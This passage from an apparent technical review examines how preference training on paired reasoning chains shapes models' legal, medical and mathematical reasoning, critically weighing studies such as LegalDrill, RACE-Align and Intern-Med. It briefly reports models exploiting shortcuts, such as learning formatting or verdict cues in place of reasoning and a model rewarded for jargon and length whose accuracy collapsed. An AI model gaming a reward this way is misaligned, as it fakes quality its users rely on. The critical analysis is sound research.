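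Training on pairs of wrong answers is another way to separate an answer's quality from its correctness. In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), Yao, Ding and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only on such pairs, with the less wrong answer in each as the preferred one. The four tasks were finding the shortest path through a network, filling three linked blanks with names that fit a set of facts, writing a biography, and answering multiple-choice questions that test common sense. On the network task, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11 if the shortest has length 5.

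GPT-4o graded the answers without seeing the solution. In the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most, it identified the less wrong answer 70.9% of the time. Training raised the share of fully correct answers by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the tasks and ways of choosing pairs, although the training data contained no fully correct answers.

Including correct answers still helped. On the three tasks where Yao and colleagues compared them, pairs of right and wrong answers raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while the best set of wrong-only pairs raised it by 6.4. Almost all of the difference came from the fill-in-the-blanks task, where pairs with right answers raised accuracy from 55.5% to about 80% and wrong-only pairs reached at most 62.7%. On the shortest-path task, the best wrong-only result was slightly higher than the best with right answers. Perhaps the model can learn much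 of the search method from a nearly right path, but still lacks a fact it needs after training on a nearly right set of names. Much specialist work depends on knowing such facts.

Two results weaken the case that the model was learning what makes reasoning good. First, the gains in accuracy were not significantly related to how often the labels were right, and training on labels computed from the true solutions worked no better overall than training on GPT-4o's labels. Second, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 points on two related tasks that the model had not trained on. Each test set had about 40 to 60 questions, which is too few to settle either point.

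### The style of the two generators

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the model in training can learn to tell their outputs apart. Curci and colleagues calculated how well a single stylistic feature would predict which response was chosen. Suppose the chosen generator uses headings in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected generator independently uses them in a share $p_r$. If only one response in a pair has headings, a reader who knows nothing about quality guesses that it is the chosen one. Otherwise, the reader guesses at random.

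The guess is right whenever only the chosen response has headings, which happens with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$. The coin is right half the time in the remaining ties, so the accuracy is

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If the preferred generator uses headings at a rate of 0.9 and the rejected generator at a rate of 0.1, only the preferred chain has headings in 81% of pairs. A reader who picks the chain with headings gets those pairs right, and flipping a coin when both or neither have headings adds another 9%, for an accuracy of 90%. If the rejected generator uses headings more often, the reader can guess the other way, so accuracy depends only on the size of the difference between the two rates. Collecting more pairs from the same generators does not lower this accuracy, because the rates stay the same.

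The bias within a subject can be worse than the dataset average suggests. Suppose half the questions are about contracts and half about criminal law. The chosen generator uses headings in 90% of its contract answers and 10% of its criminal ones, and the rejected generator does the reverse. Both use headings in half their answers, so headings don't predict the label across the whole dataset, but within each subject, whether an answer has headings predicts its label 90% of the time. The model can tell the subject from the question, so it can learn to favour headings in contract law and avoid them in criminal law.

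To measure how strong such cues are, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, bullet points and the marks around the final answer, but not length. A simple classifier using only these features could usually separate chosen from rejected responses. For responses from one pair of OLMo 2 models, it had an 83% chance of scoring a random chosen response above a random rejected one. For another pair of generators, the chance was 100%.

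They then trained OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, and on five replacement sets. Each replacement set used the same questions but took all its responses from a single pair of models, and the larger model's response was the chosen one.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Change with judged, many-model data | Average change with single-pair data |
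|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6 | +7.8 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 26.9 | +4.5 | +0.3 |
| MATH-500 | 14.6 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| GSM8K | 51.9 | +6.3 | +0.5 |
| Average | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 |

The single-pair datasets averaged between −0.88 and +0.67, so no one pair caused the poor result. Across this and their other experiments, the models in training learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on single-pair data than on the judged data, but they did not become better at the tasks. This is what one would expect if they were learning to recognise the generators.

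The original data differed from the single pairs in having both many generators and a judge. To separate the two effects, Curci and colleagues built another dataset from nine generators with no judge, ranking the generators by their benchmark scores, and trained four other models on it. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for a second and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, but fell slightly for the fourth. For the three that improved, using more generators closed between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap between single pairs and the judged data. The judge may account for much of the rest. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic features and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

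They also generated all the responses with thinking mode switched off, so the pairs contained none of the long private reasoning chains that models such as Qwen3 can write before answering. The result therefore applies to ordinary answers, some with short worked solutions, and may not carry over to pairs of long reasoning chains.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from single pairs. The study used 7,473 GSM8K questions to train Qwen3-8B, which had an average score of 72.5 on four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. The average rose to 73.3 with a pair of Llama 3.2 models, to 74.7 with a pair of Qwen3 models, and to 77.2 with two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When exactly one of the two responses had the right answer, that response came from the larger model only about 66% of the time.

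In their experiments on answering questions with a search engine, the behaviours the model learned depended on which models produced the pairs. They used ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model and includes imitation of the chosen response in its loss. Before training, Qwen3-8B checked the information it had found in 57% of cases and adapted its searches in 24%. Training on pairs from two Qwen3 models raised checking to 76% and lowered adaptation to 15%. Training on pairs from two models built for search raised adaptation to 89% and lowered checking to 5%.

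The model seems to have learned reasoning habits such as checking and adapting in much the same way as formatting habits, from consistent differences between two generators. Nobody had labelled these reasoning habits as good. Training on pairs from a third family of generators lowered the score on a multi-step search test by 1.3 points, even though the larger model's output was the preferred one in each pair. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models in this family had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in more than ability.

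### The form of the reasoning

A reasoning chain's form is the order of its steps, such as collecting facts before exploring options. In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) tried to teach form without teaching subject knowledge. The training pairs covered seven fields, including supply chains, office politics and event crises, that were far removed from the academic tests that followed.

A large Qwen3 model wrote both responses in each pair. The chosen response began with a plan for where to use each of its markers, which divided the reasoning into fact-checking, ordinary calculation and wider exploration. The rejected response was fluent and competent but contained a deliberate flaw from a list of 31 types, which included misusing the markers, such as by exploring before establishing the facts, and errors in content, such as inventing a compliance rule. After removing anything that closely resembled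 a test question, Ubukata trained Qwen3-8B on the remaining 5,079 pairs with ORPO.

Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 43.0% to 52.9% on GPQA. The model got its best MMLU-Pro score when it wasn't prompted to use the markers, so it seems to have learned to organise its reasoning without them. Its GPQA responses were also less than half as long.

Much of the GPQA gain came from the trained model finishing its responses more often. The original model gave no usable answer 31% of the time, and the trained model 4% of the time. If each missing answer gets 25% credit, the expected score for a random guess, the scores become 50.8% and 54.5%, and the gain shrinks from 9.9 points to 3.7. On 198 questions, that is about seven more right answers. MMLU-Pro responses had a limit of 2,048 tokens and the original model's averaged 1,742, so the limit probably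 lowered its score there too. Ubukata reports no similar correction for that test.

It is also unclear which part of the pairs produced the results. ORPO trains the model both to imitate the chosen response and to favor it over the rejected one, and D-CoT includes no comparison with the same pairs without their markers. The results suggest that some habits transfer between unrelated fields, especially stopping once the work is done. Setting out the facts and the governing rule before calculating would also be a good habit for the limitation question, but the model would still need to know that the period runs from the breach.

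### Fitting the findings together

The studies disagree most sharply about single pairs of generators, which had almost no effect for Curci and colleagues but worked for Sun and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, as they had for Geng and colleagues and for Olmo 3. The length of the reasoning might explain part of this disagreement. In a short answer, formatting may be the most consistent difference between a larger and a smaller model. A long chain has many more steps, so there are more places where the stronger model's reasoning can be more coherent. Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their best pair came from models trained to write long reasoning and their weakest from ordinary Llama models.

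But the studies also differ in their questions, the models they trained and the size of their updates, and Geng and colleagues had good results with ordinary responses. None of the studies compares the same generators with thinking on and off, which would be the direct test.

The studies may disagree about correct answers because their models had different amounts left to learn, and a correct answer is more informative to a model that rarely finds one. Lee and colleagues' model already solved 91% of the problems in MATH-500 and was trained with tiny updates. Yao and colleagues' model began at 14% on shortest paths and 55.5% on the fill-in-the-blanks task.

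Style and step quality can both explain what the model learns, because the formula for headings applies to any feature of a chain, including a legal one. Suppose the stronger generator uses headings in 90% of its chains and the weaker one in 10%, and that they correctly count the limitation period from the breach in 70% and 50% of their chains, respectively. Headings then predict the label 90% of the time. The correct starting date, which is the difference that matters to a lawyer, predicts it only 60% of the time, though that is still better than chance.

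DPO's loss makes this worse, because a pair's weight in the update shrinks as its margin grows. If headings alone bring the margin to 3, the weight falls to less than a tenth of its initial value, and the model then learns little from the pair about the starting date.

A developer can avoid this by having one model write both chains and an expert in the field choose between them. That model's habits then appear equally often in preferred and dispreferred chains, so they don't predict which chain was preferred unless the choice depends on them. A lawyer who finds chains with headings easier to read may prefer them, and so may a judge model. Developers can check for this before training by running a classifier like Curci and colleagues' on the pairs, which takes little work.

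## Legal reasoning: pairs built from diagnosed errors

A lawyer first works out what a statute or contract requires, then splits the requirement into elements and checks each one against the facts. In tort cases, where a claimant seeks compensation for harm, *LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides liability into conduct, harm, causation and fault. Misreading the statute or contract can reverse the verdict even if every later step is valid.

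Kang, Liu and colleagues note in *JPO* (2026) that a model can also predict the right criminal charge while citing statutes that don't support it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found almost no relation between how well a model reasoned and whether its prediction matched the court's ruling.

Training in generic logic may not help much either. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three models on an existing set of legal syllogisms, which derive a conclusion from a rule and some facts. All three got worse at analysing tort cases.

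### Reproducing an error on purpose

In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) build their pairs from mistakes made by the model they are training. They wanted models small enough to run on a firm's own computers, because legal documents are often confidential. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which they call students. A stronger model, either Qwen3-30B or GPT-4o, acted as both auditor and teacher.

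The student first answers yes-or-no legal questions step by step. Suppose it answers the limitation question with the signature chain. The auditor receives the question, the correct verdict, the student's response and a list of common legal mistakes. It identifies the error and writes an instruction for reproducing it in an unrelated case, without mentioning particular clauses or parties. Here the instruction might be to start a time limit from the date of the agreement, even when the law sets a later start. One example from Li and colleagues is to ignore the time frame when calculating a limitation period.

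These instructions go into a bank, and the system draws several for each training question, so most come from mistakes on other questions. The teacher uses each instruction to write a rejected chain that contains the error without pointing it out. It then reads that chain and writes a chosen one that corrects the error. A mistake about one contract can therefore produce flawed chains about many others, which makes it harder for the student to learn a shortcut tied to one set of facts.

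Digit corruption has a legal counterpart in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), which describes a method that corrupts citations taken from a register of Ukrainian court decisions. It warns that the resulting pairs are easier to tell apart than the accuracy figure suggests.

The student model could also tell LegalDrill's chains apart without learning any law. The same teacher model writes both chains, but the prompt for the rejected one tells it to write as a confused student and always end in the wrong verdict. The grace-year chain reaches the right verdict, so it could never be a rejected response. No pair therefore teaches the student model to avoid bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and the model can reduce the loss by learning verdicts alone.

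### Keeping the pairs that mislead the student

Some pairs teach the student little because it can already tell which chain is better. To remove them, Li and colleagues show the student one chain at a time and ask whether it is correct. The student's confidence in a chain $y$ is

$$s(y) = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{incorrect})}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the student gives to each of the two words. The difficulty score is its confidence in the rejected chain minus its confidence in the chosen one:

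$$D = s(y_l) - s(y_w)$$

Suppose the student reads the signature chain and gives "correct" a probability of 0.42 and "incorrect" 0.18. Its confidence in the chain is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), or 0.70. For the sound chain the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.30, so its confidence is 0.40. The difficulty score is the first confidence minus the second, or +0.30, and the pair stays in the training set if the threshold is 0. If the confidences were 0.20 and 0.90, the score would be −0.70 and the pair would be dropped. Li and colleagues preferred comparing these confidences to comparing the probabilities of the chains themselves, which depend on length and wording.

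The score does not show whether the student or the teacher is mistaken. If the teacher has labelled the worse chain as chosen and the student rightly prefers the other, the score is positive and the filter keeps the pair. The filter therefore raises the share of mislabelled pairs when the student judges chains well, and is closer to random when it judges them badly.

These students are probably weak judges. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two Chinese legal responses, using 1,331 pairs that human annotators verified. Qwen3-1.7B was right 67.7% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 55.4%, while guessing would give 50%.

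After filtering, the student learns to imitate the chosen chains, and then DPO trains it on the pairs. In later rounds, the updated student supplies new mistakes and DPO runs again, with the previous round's model as the reference.

### Results on contracts, tax law and privacy

The public tests all use yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They cover terms of service, types of contract clause, whether a simplified tax rule applies to a given set of facts, and whether a statement matches a privacy policy.

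A judge model, Qwen3-8B, also checked each response for errors. It was instructed to reject any response with the wrong verdict, so judged reasoning tends to rise with accuracy. Dividing judged reasoning by accuracy removes this effect and estimates how often the judge found no error in responses with the right verdict. The table gives scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter student before and after training with the Qwen teacher.

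| Task | Accuracy | Judged reasoning | No error found, among right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 0.79 → 0.96 | 0.70 → 0.89 | 89% → 93% |
| Contract clauses | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 93% → 89% |
| Tax statutes | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.37 → 0.42 | 56% → 58% |
| Privacy policies | 0.47 → 0.85 | 0.30 → 0.59 | 64% → 69% |

On consumer contracts, the score for judged reasoning rose by 19 points, but the increase in correct verdicts alone would account for about 15 of them. On contract clauses, the share of correct verdicts with clean reasoning fell, though the whole dataset has only 88 questions.

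The tax task most resembles the limitation question, because the model must apply a rule to facts. Accuracy rose by seven points, but F1, which is harder to inflate by favouring the more common answer, rose only from 0.38 to 0.39. A better teacher made little difference. GPT-4o itself scored 0.62 on this task and the Qwen teacher scored 0.51, but their students scored 0.43 and 0.42.

On privacy policies, the student reached an accuracy of 0.85 with the Qwen teacher but only 0.60 with GPT-4o, fairly close to the teachers' own scores of 0.83 and 0.67. Both teachers had the correct verdicts when they wrote the chains, so the gap probably comes from their reasoning. This is some of the better evidence that the student learns from the chains as well as the verdicts.

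Li and colleagues also trained students on two private sets of documents from the financial industry, with GPT-4o as the teacher. On powers of attorney, which authorise one person to act for another, the larger student's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.92 and the score for its reasoning rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On trust documents, accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and the reasoning score from 0.51 to 0.70. The share of correct verdicts with no error found rose from about 64% to 79% on powers of attorney and from 65% to 78% on trust documents, far more than on the public tests. But each set repeats about a dozen fixed questions, such as whether the agent may trade securities, so the student may have learned a standard argument for each question.

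Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised accuracy in every setting Li and colleagues tried. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and 1,000 to 2,000 pairs were usually enough. They did not test the method without the auditor or the difficulty score, so it is unclear whether diagnosed errors work better than the student's ordinary wrong answers.

### Whose standard the student learns

In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B, LegalDrill's judge, picked the better response 75.7% of the time, or 82.3% when it had a reference answer. Using several judges might not help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, three model judges agreed with one another much more than the human annotators did, yet their scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators barely agreed on how comprehensive the reasoning was, which limits how closely any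 judge could match them.

The teacher's standard can also be doubtful, as one of Li and colleagues' sample pairs shows. An app's privacy policy lists "Wi-Fi mac address in your area", a hardware identifier, among the data the app may collect. The question is whether the policy describes third parties, such as ad networks or analytics services, collecting the user's MAC address, and the official answer is yes.

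Part of the argument in the chosen chain is that third parties may collect the address because the policy does not forbid it. The objection in the rejected chain is that the clause only mentions collection by the app, which looks like the more careful reading on the text alone. The chosen chain also refers to a restriction on precise location data that isn't in the quoted clause. This seems to have come from the error instruction, which used location data as its example.

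Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student answered no, for much the same reasons as the rejected chain. Afterwards it answered yes and pointed out that the policy does not prohibit such collection. So the training seems to have changed the student's legal logic here, arguably for the worse.

### Other pairs in law and finance

Xie and colleagues tested the application of law more directly. After consulting judges and lawyers, they set out the steps of a tort analysis and had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning chains following those steps from about 10,600 Chinese judgments. These chains were the chosen responses, and ordinary answers from three untrained models were the rejected ones. GPT-4o then scored the trained models on 1,000 other cases, comparing each element with the real judgment. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B, out of 100.

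| Method | Overall | Statutes | Liability | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 30.7 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Steps described in the prompt | 53.3 | 39.9 | 32.5 | 27.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.4 | 43.7 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 42.0 | 25.6 | 21.0 |

DPO made the model better at naming the relevant statutes but slightly worse at deciding liability and damages, where it has to apply them. Fine-tuning beat DPO overall on all three models, and describing the steps in the prompt beat DPO on two. The comparison may understate DPO's effectiveness, because DPO ran for about as many updates as fine-tuning but with half as many examples per update. But the pairs contrast answers that follow the prescribed steps with answers that don't, so the model may mostly learn the format from them.

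*From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated errors on a much larger scale. A language model wrote fluent answers with subtle faults, such as a wrong statute or an unsupported conclusion, to more than 43,000 Chinese requests for legal advice. Legal professionals reviewed the data. DPO made the trained models' answers overlap more with reference answers, but similar wording is weak evidence of similar reasoning. Human raters scored reasoning only for a larger system in which several models draft and revise each answer.

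The chosen answers in that dataset were also about 36% longer than the rejected ones. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) warns that such differences can confound what a legal reward model learns. In an extreme case, Sahoo and Shenk (*Better Call Reward*, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 16 yes-or-no legal tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.07, mainly because its responses hit a length limit before reaching an answer.

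Work in finance has produced less evidence about reasoning. *FinDPO* (2025) applies DPO to sentiment analysis for trading, a task that requires a label rather than an argument. *Fin-PRM* (2025) is closer to expert supervision of reasoning. It uses DeepSeek-R1 to write reasoning chains for Chinese finance exam questions that come with expert-written analyses, then trains a grader on labels for individual steps and whole chains. A developer could use such a grader to rank chains for DPO.

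### Reasoning graded by legal experts

The best evidence from expert graders comes from reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 240,000 Chinese criminal cases, using reasoning chains that went from facts to statutes to charge to sentence. They then rewarded the model for matching the real judgment, including all four steps and keeping neighbouring steps consistent. Three legal experts marked each step in 800 cases as acceptable or not, without knowing which version of the model had written it. The table shows the share of steps they accepted.

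| Version | Facts | Statutes | Charge | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the model's conclusions depended on the facts. Their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases before training, 61% after fine-tuning and 83% after reinforcement learning.

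That last figure fell to 60% when the teacher wrote the fine-tuning chains by working backwards from the judgment. LegalDrill also gives its teacher the verdict in advance. It prompts the teacher to write the reasoning first, which may reduce the problem, but Li and colleagues did not test whether their student's verdict changes when a decisive fact changes.

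## Medical reasoning: pairs built from retrieved knowledge and clinical steps

A model can reach a wrong medical conclusion because it lacks a fact or because it reasons badly from the facts it has. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gives an example of each. Asked about a patient who lost hearing after chemotherapy, one model correctly linked the symptoms to the treatment but blamed carboplatin instead of cisplatin and misdescribed how carboplatin works. In the other example, every medical fact in the chain was correct, but the model settled on fluorometholone, a steroid eye drop, without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects.

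DPO treats these two failures alike, lowering the probability of the whole rejected chain relative to the chosen one. But a pair that corrects the fact about carboplatin helps mainly with questions about that drug, while learning to compare treatments could help with almost any case. The limitation question is ambiguous in the same way, because a model that counts the period from signature may not know the rule or may know it and fail to apply it. But medicine has far more facts to get wrong, and a few thousand pairs can cover only a small share of them.

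### Measuring knowledge and inference separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* uses two measures, after GPT-4o has divided each chain into steps. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose medical claims agree with textbooks, again according to GPT-4o. Info Gain tracks how surprising the correct answer looks to a separate, untrained model after each step. The measure of surprise is perplexity (PPL), which falls as the answer becomes more predictable. For a chain of $t$ steps,

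$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i\big) = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, which gives the second form. Info Gain therefore depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. If perplexity falls from 9 to 3, a four-step chain scores 1.5 and an eight-step chain scores 0.75, even if the extra steps are harmless remarks.

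The table shows how training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 40,000 medical questions changed both measures. Fine-tuning used written reasoning chains, reinforcement learning used only the final answers, and the training did not include DPO.

| Training | Knowledge Index | Info Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.4 | 0.22 |

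*Knowledge or Reasoning?* concludes that fine-tuning adds knowledge but weakens reasoning. But the drop in Info Gain may largely reflect wordiness, since fine-tuning also added redundant steps. The Knowledge Index can also rise without the model learning anything. A chain with six correct claims out of ten scores 60%, and deleting two of the wrong ones raises the score to 75%. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning works roughly this way, by steering the model away from chains that contain false claims.

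Neither measure fully reflects changes in accuracy. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, average accuracy on five medical benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but the Knowledge Index rose by less than a point and Info Gain barely changed. For a model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same sequence lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5%.

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, sorted whole questions, rather than individual steps, into knowledge and reasoning. They trained a classifier on expert labels and applied it to 11 benchmarks, where it labeled only 32.8% of questions as mainly requiring reasoning. The classifier agreed with expert labels on 81% of held-out questions, but a rule based only on word count reached 72%, so the "reasoning" label partly reflects a question's greater length.

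They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three medical datasets, with and without the reasoning chains. The figures are accuracy on the reasoning questions.

| Training data | Answers only | Chains and answers |
|---|---|---|
| medical-o1 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| MedReason | 44.4 | 41.2 |
| m23k | 38.3 | 47.1 |

Reasoning chains clearly helped only with m23k, where they came from DeepSeek-R1 and were much longer than the GPT-4o chains in the other two datasets. In those two, most of the gain seems to have come from training on the questions and answers. A study that trains on pairs of medical chains therefore needs to compare them with pairs of bare answers before attributing a gain in accuracy to the reasoning.

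Thapa and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a mistake by starting each response with a wrong guess and a promise to think again. This lowered the m23k model's overall accuracy from 56.1% to 45.3%. When about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples included false starts, the model scored 56.6% normally and 53.8% after a wrong guess. Like preference pairs, these examples show the model an error and its correction, but imitating them was enough to nearly close the gap. However, the training and test sentences were very similar, so the model may have learned to ignore a stock phrase.

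### Fine-tuning and DPO on clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compare the two training methods most directly in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They fine-tuned two models on each of several tasks, selected the best version, and then applied DPO to it. Each cell below gives the score before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct.

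| Task | Measure | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment questions | Percent correct | 7 → 28 → 36 | 22 → 33 → 40 |
| Summarising discharge notes | Rating from 1 to 5 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message | F1 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 → 0.66 |
| Judging a message's urgency | F1 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
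| Spotting urinary tract infections | F1 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |

The paper's abstract reports a score of 0.52 for fine-tuned Mistral on choosing who answers, but its results section reports 0.58. DPO performed significantly better than fine-tuning on the first three tasks for both models, and on judging urgency for Llama only. It made no significant difference to spotting infections, where the rule was explicit and fine-tuning had already brought both models close to a perfect score. DPO also took two to four times as much computation as fine-tuning.

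Savage and colleagues trained models on diagnosis and treatment pairs that contained no reasoning. The chosen response was the correct exam answer, and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. At least two physicians graded each trained model's answers, which also contained no reasoning chains, and agreed 97.2% of the time. These experiments therefore can't support their suggestion that fine-tuning strengthens word associations, while DPO's contrast between good and bad responses enables deeper comprehension.

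The results on the message tasks are also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Each task had only two possible labels, so the rejected label was always the other one and gave the model no new information. Llama's score for choosing who answers still rose from 0.58 to 0.74. The gain must come from the way DPO uses the labels or from the extra round of training. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses, Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results, so a higher rating may partly reflect a closer resemblance to GPT-4.

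Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, compared training methods on diagnoses that came with reasoning. Following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, they divided a diagnostic argument into six parts: the evidence, the mechanism linking it to the diagnosis, the supporting principles, the case against rival diagnoses, the degree of certainty and the conclusion. Judge models rated each part. The reasoning score below is the average of the first five parts, and the conclusion is scored separately. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

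| Method | Diagnosis | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think before answering | 25.7 | 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 31.7 | 63.7 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary chains | 32.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO | 32.2 | 71.2 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 73.1 |
| Fine-tuning in three stages | 32.6 | 72.8 |

All the trained versions diagnosed about equally well, but their reasoning scores differed by up to 12 points, so training can evidently change how a model reasons without changing how often it is right. DPO scored much higher than fine-tuning on ordinary chains, but the three-stage method scored slightly higher still without using rejected chains. It used only imitation to teach the model to gather facts, then test a hypothesis, then conclude. The comparison with DPO somewhat favours the three-stage method, because Zhan and colleagues selected its training chains with the same scoring system they used to evaluate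 the models.

### A chosen chain with sources behind it

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RACE-Align*, tried to use the preference pairs to supply knowledge the model lacked. They worked on traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own rules of inference. Practitioners sort symptoms into patterns associated with organ systems and relate them through a theory of five elements. A model can learn the vocabulary without following these rules.

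Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded 5,000 questions from a public dataset to sound more natural. Qwen3-235B then answered each question directly, and its reasoning and answer became the rejected response. For the chosen response, an AI search tool first gathered material on the question. Gemini then wrote a reasoning chain that applied the field's theories and incorporated the retrieved material, followed by a formatted answer based on the chain. The small model being trained, Qwen3-1.7B, first learned to imitate the chosen responses and then underwent DPO on 4,900 of the pairs.

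Five volunteers with a background in traditional Chinese medicine graded responses to the remaining 100 questions. They read the chains as well as the answers and did not know which model had written them. The table gives their average grades on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Accuracy | Use of the field's theories | Logic and depth | Richness of information | Clarity of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
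| Before training | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| After imitation | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| After DPO | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The grade for using the field's theories changed most, by 3.0 points, but 2.3 of those came from imitation. DPO's better result was in logic and depth, where it added 0.8 points after imitation had added only 0.1. Accuracy fell sharply after imitation, and DPO recovered only part of the loss. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also rated the original model as the most accurate and the imitation model as the least.

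The loss of accuracy may arise because Gemini had the retrieved material when it wrote the chosen chains, but the training prompt contained only the question. The small model therefore learned to state specific facts without the sources that supported them. A model trained this way might learn to sound well sourced and invent facts to fill the gaps, like the grace year in the limitation example.

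The gain in logic cannot be credited to better reasoning alone, because the two chains in each pair differed in several ways. They were written by different models, only one of which had sources, and only Gemini's instructions asked for the field's theories and a structured answer. The rejected chains also came from the same family as the model in training, so DPO may have pushed the small model away from its own family's style. Yan and colleagues didn't run a fairer test, in which one model would write both chains under the same instructions, with sources for the chosen chain only. They also used the 100 graded questions to choose some of their training settings, which makes the grades less independent.

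Another option is to teach the model medical facts before training it on preference pairs. *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2025) did this for Japanese medicine. It first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a large body of medical text, including material from the national licensing exam, and then on preference pairs with the combined loss that Pang and colleagues had used for maths. Because the model has already learned the facts, the pairs can be used less to teach knowledge and more to train how the model uses it.

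### Credit for clinical checkpoints

Preference pairs are only one way to train medical reasoning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), lists three medical models that used DPO and five that used GRPO, the group-based form of reinforcement learning. Intern-Med, released in November 2026, belongs mainly with the GRPO models.

For each question, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Med*, set out a list of checkpoints, which are the intermediate conclusions that a sound solution should reach. These might include a key piece of evidence, a rival diagnosis to consider and the final decision. A judge model then reads each sampled response one step at a time and records which checkpoints it has correctly established so far. That set is the response's clinical state, and it can only grow. If step $t$ adds $\Delta_t$ checkpoints, its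 weight is

$$w_t = 1 + \alpha\,\Delta_t$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. After rescaling so that the average token weight is one, the algorithm multiplies each step's weight by the response's overall score, which is positive if the response did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse.

In a successful response, this weighting gives the most credit to the steps that made progress, but in a failed one it penalises those steps the most. Suppose a response to the hearing-loss question has two steps of equal length. The first correctly links the symptoms to chemotherapy, which is a checkpoint, and the second wrongly identifies carboplatin as the cause. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 2 and 1, or 1.33 and 0.67 after rescaling. If the response's overall score is −1, the correct step receives −1.33 and the mistake only −0.67. A preference pair that branched after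 the first step would penalise only the mistake.

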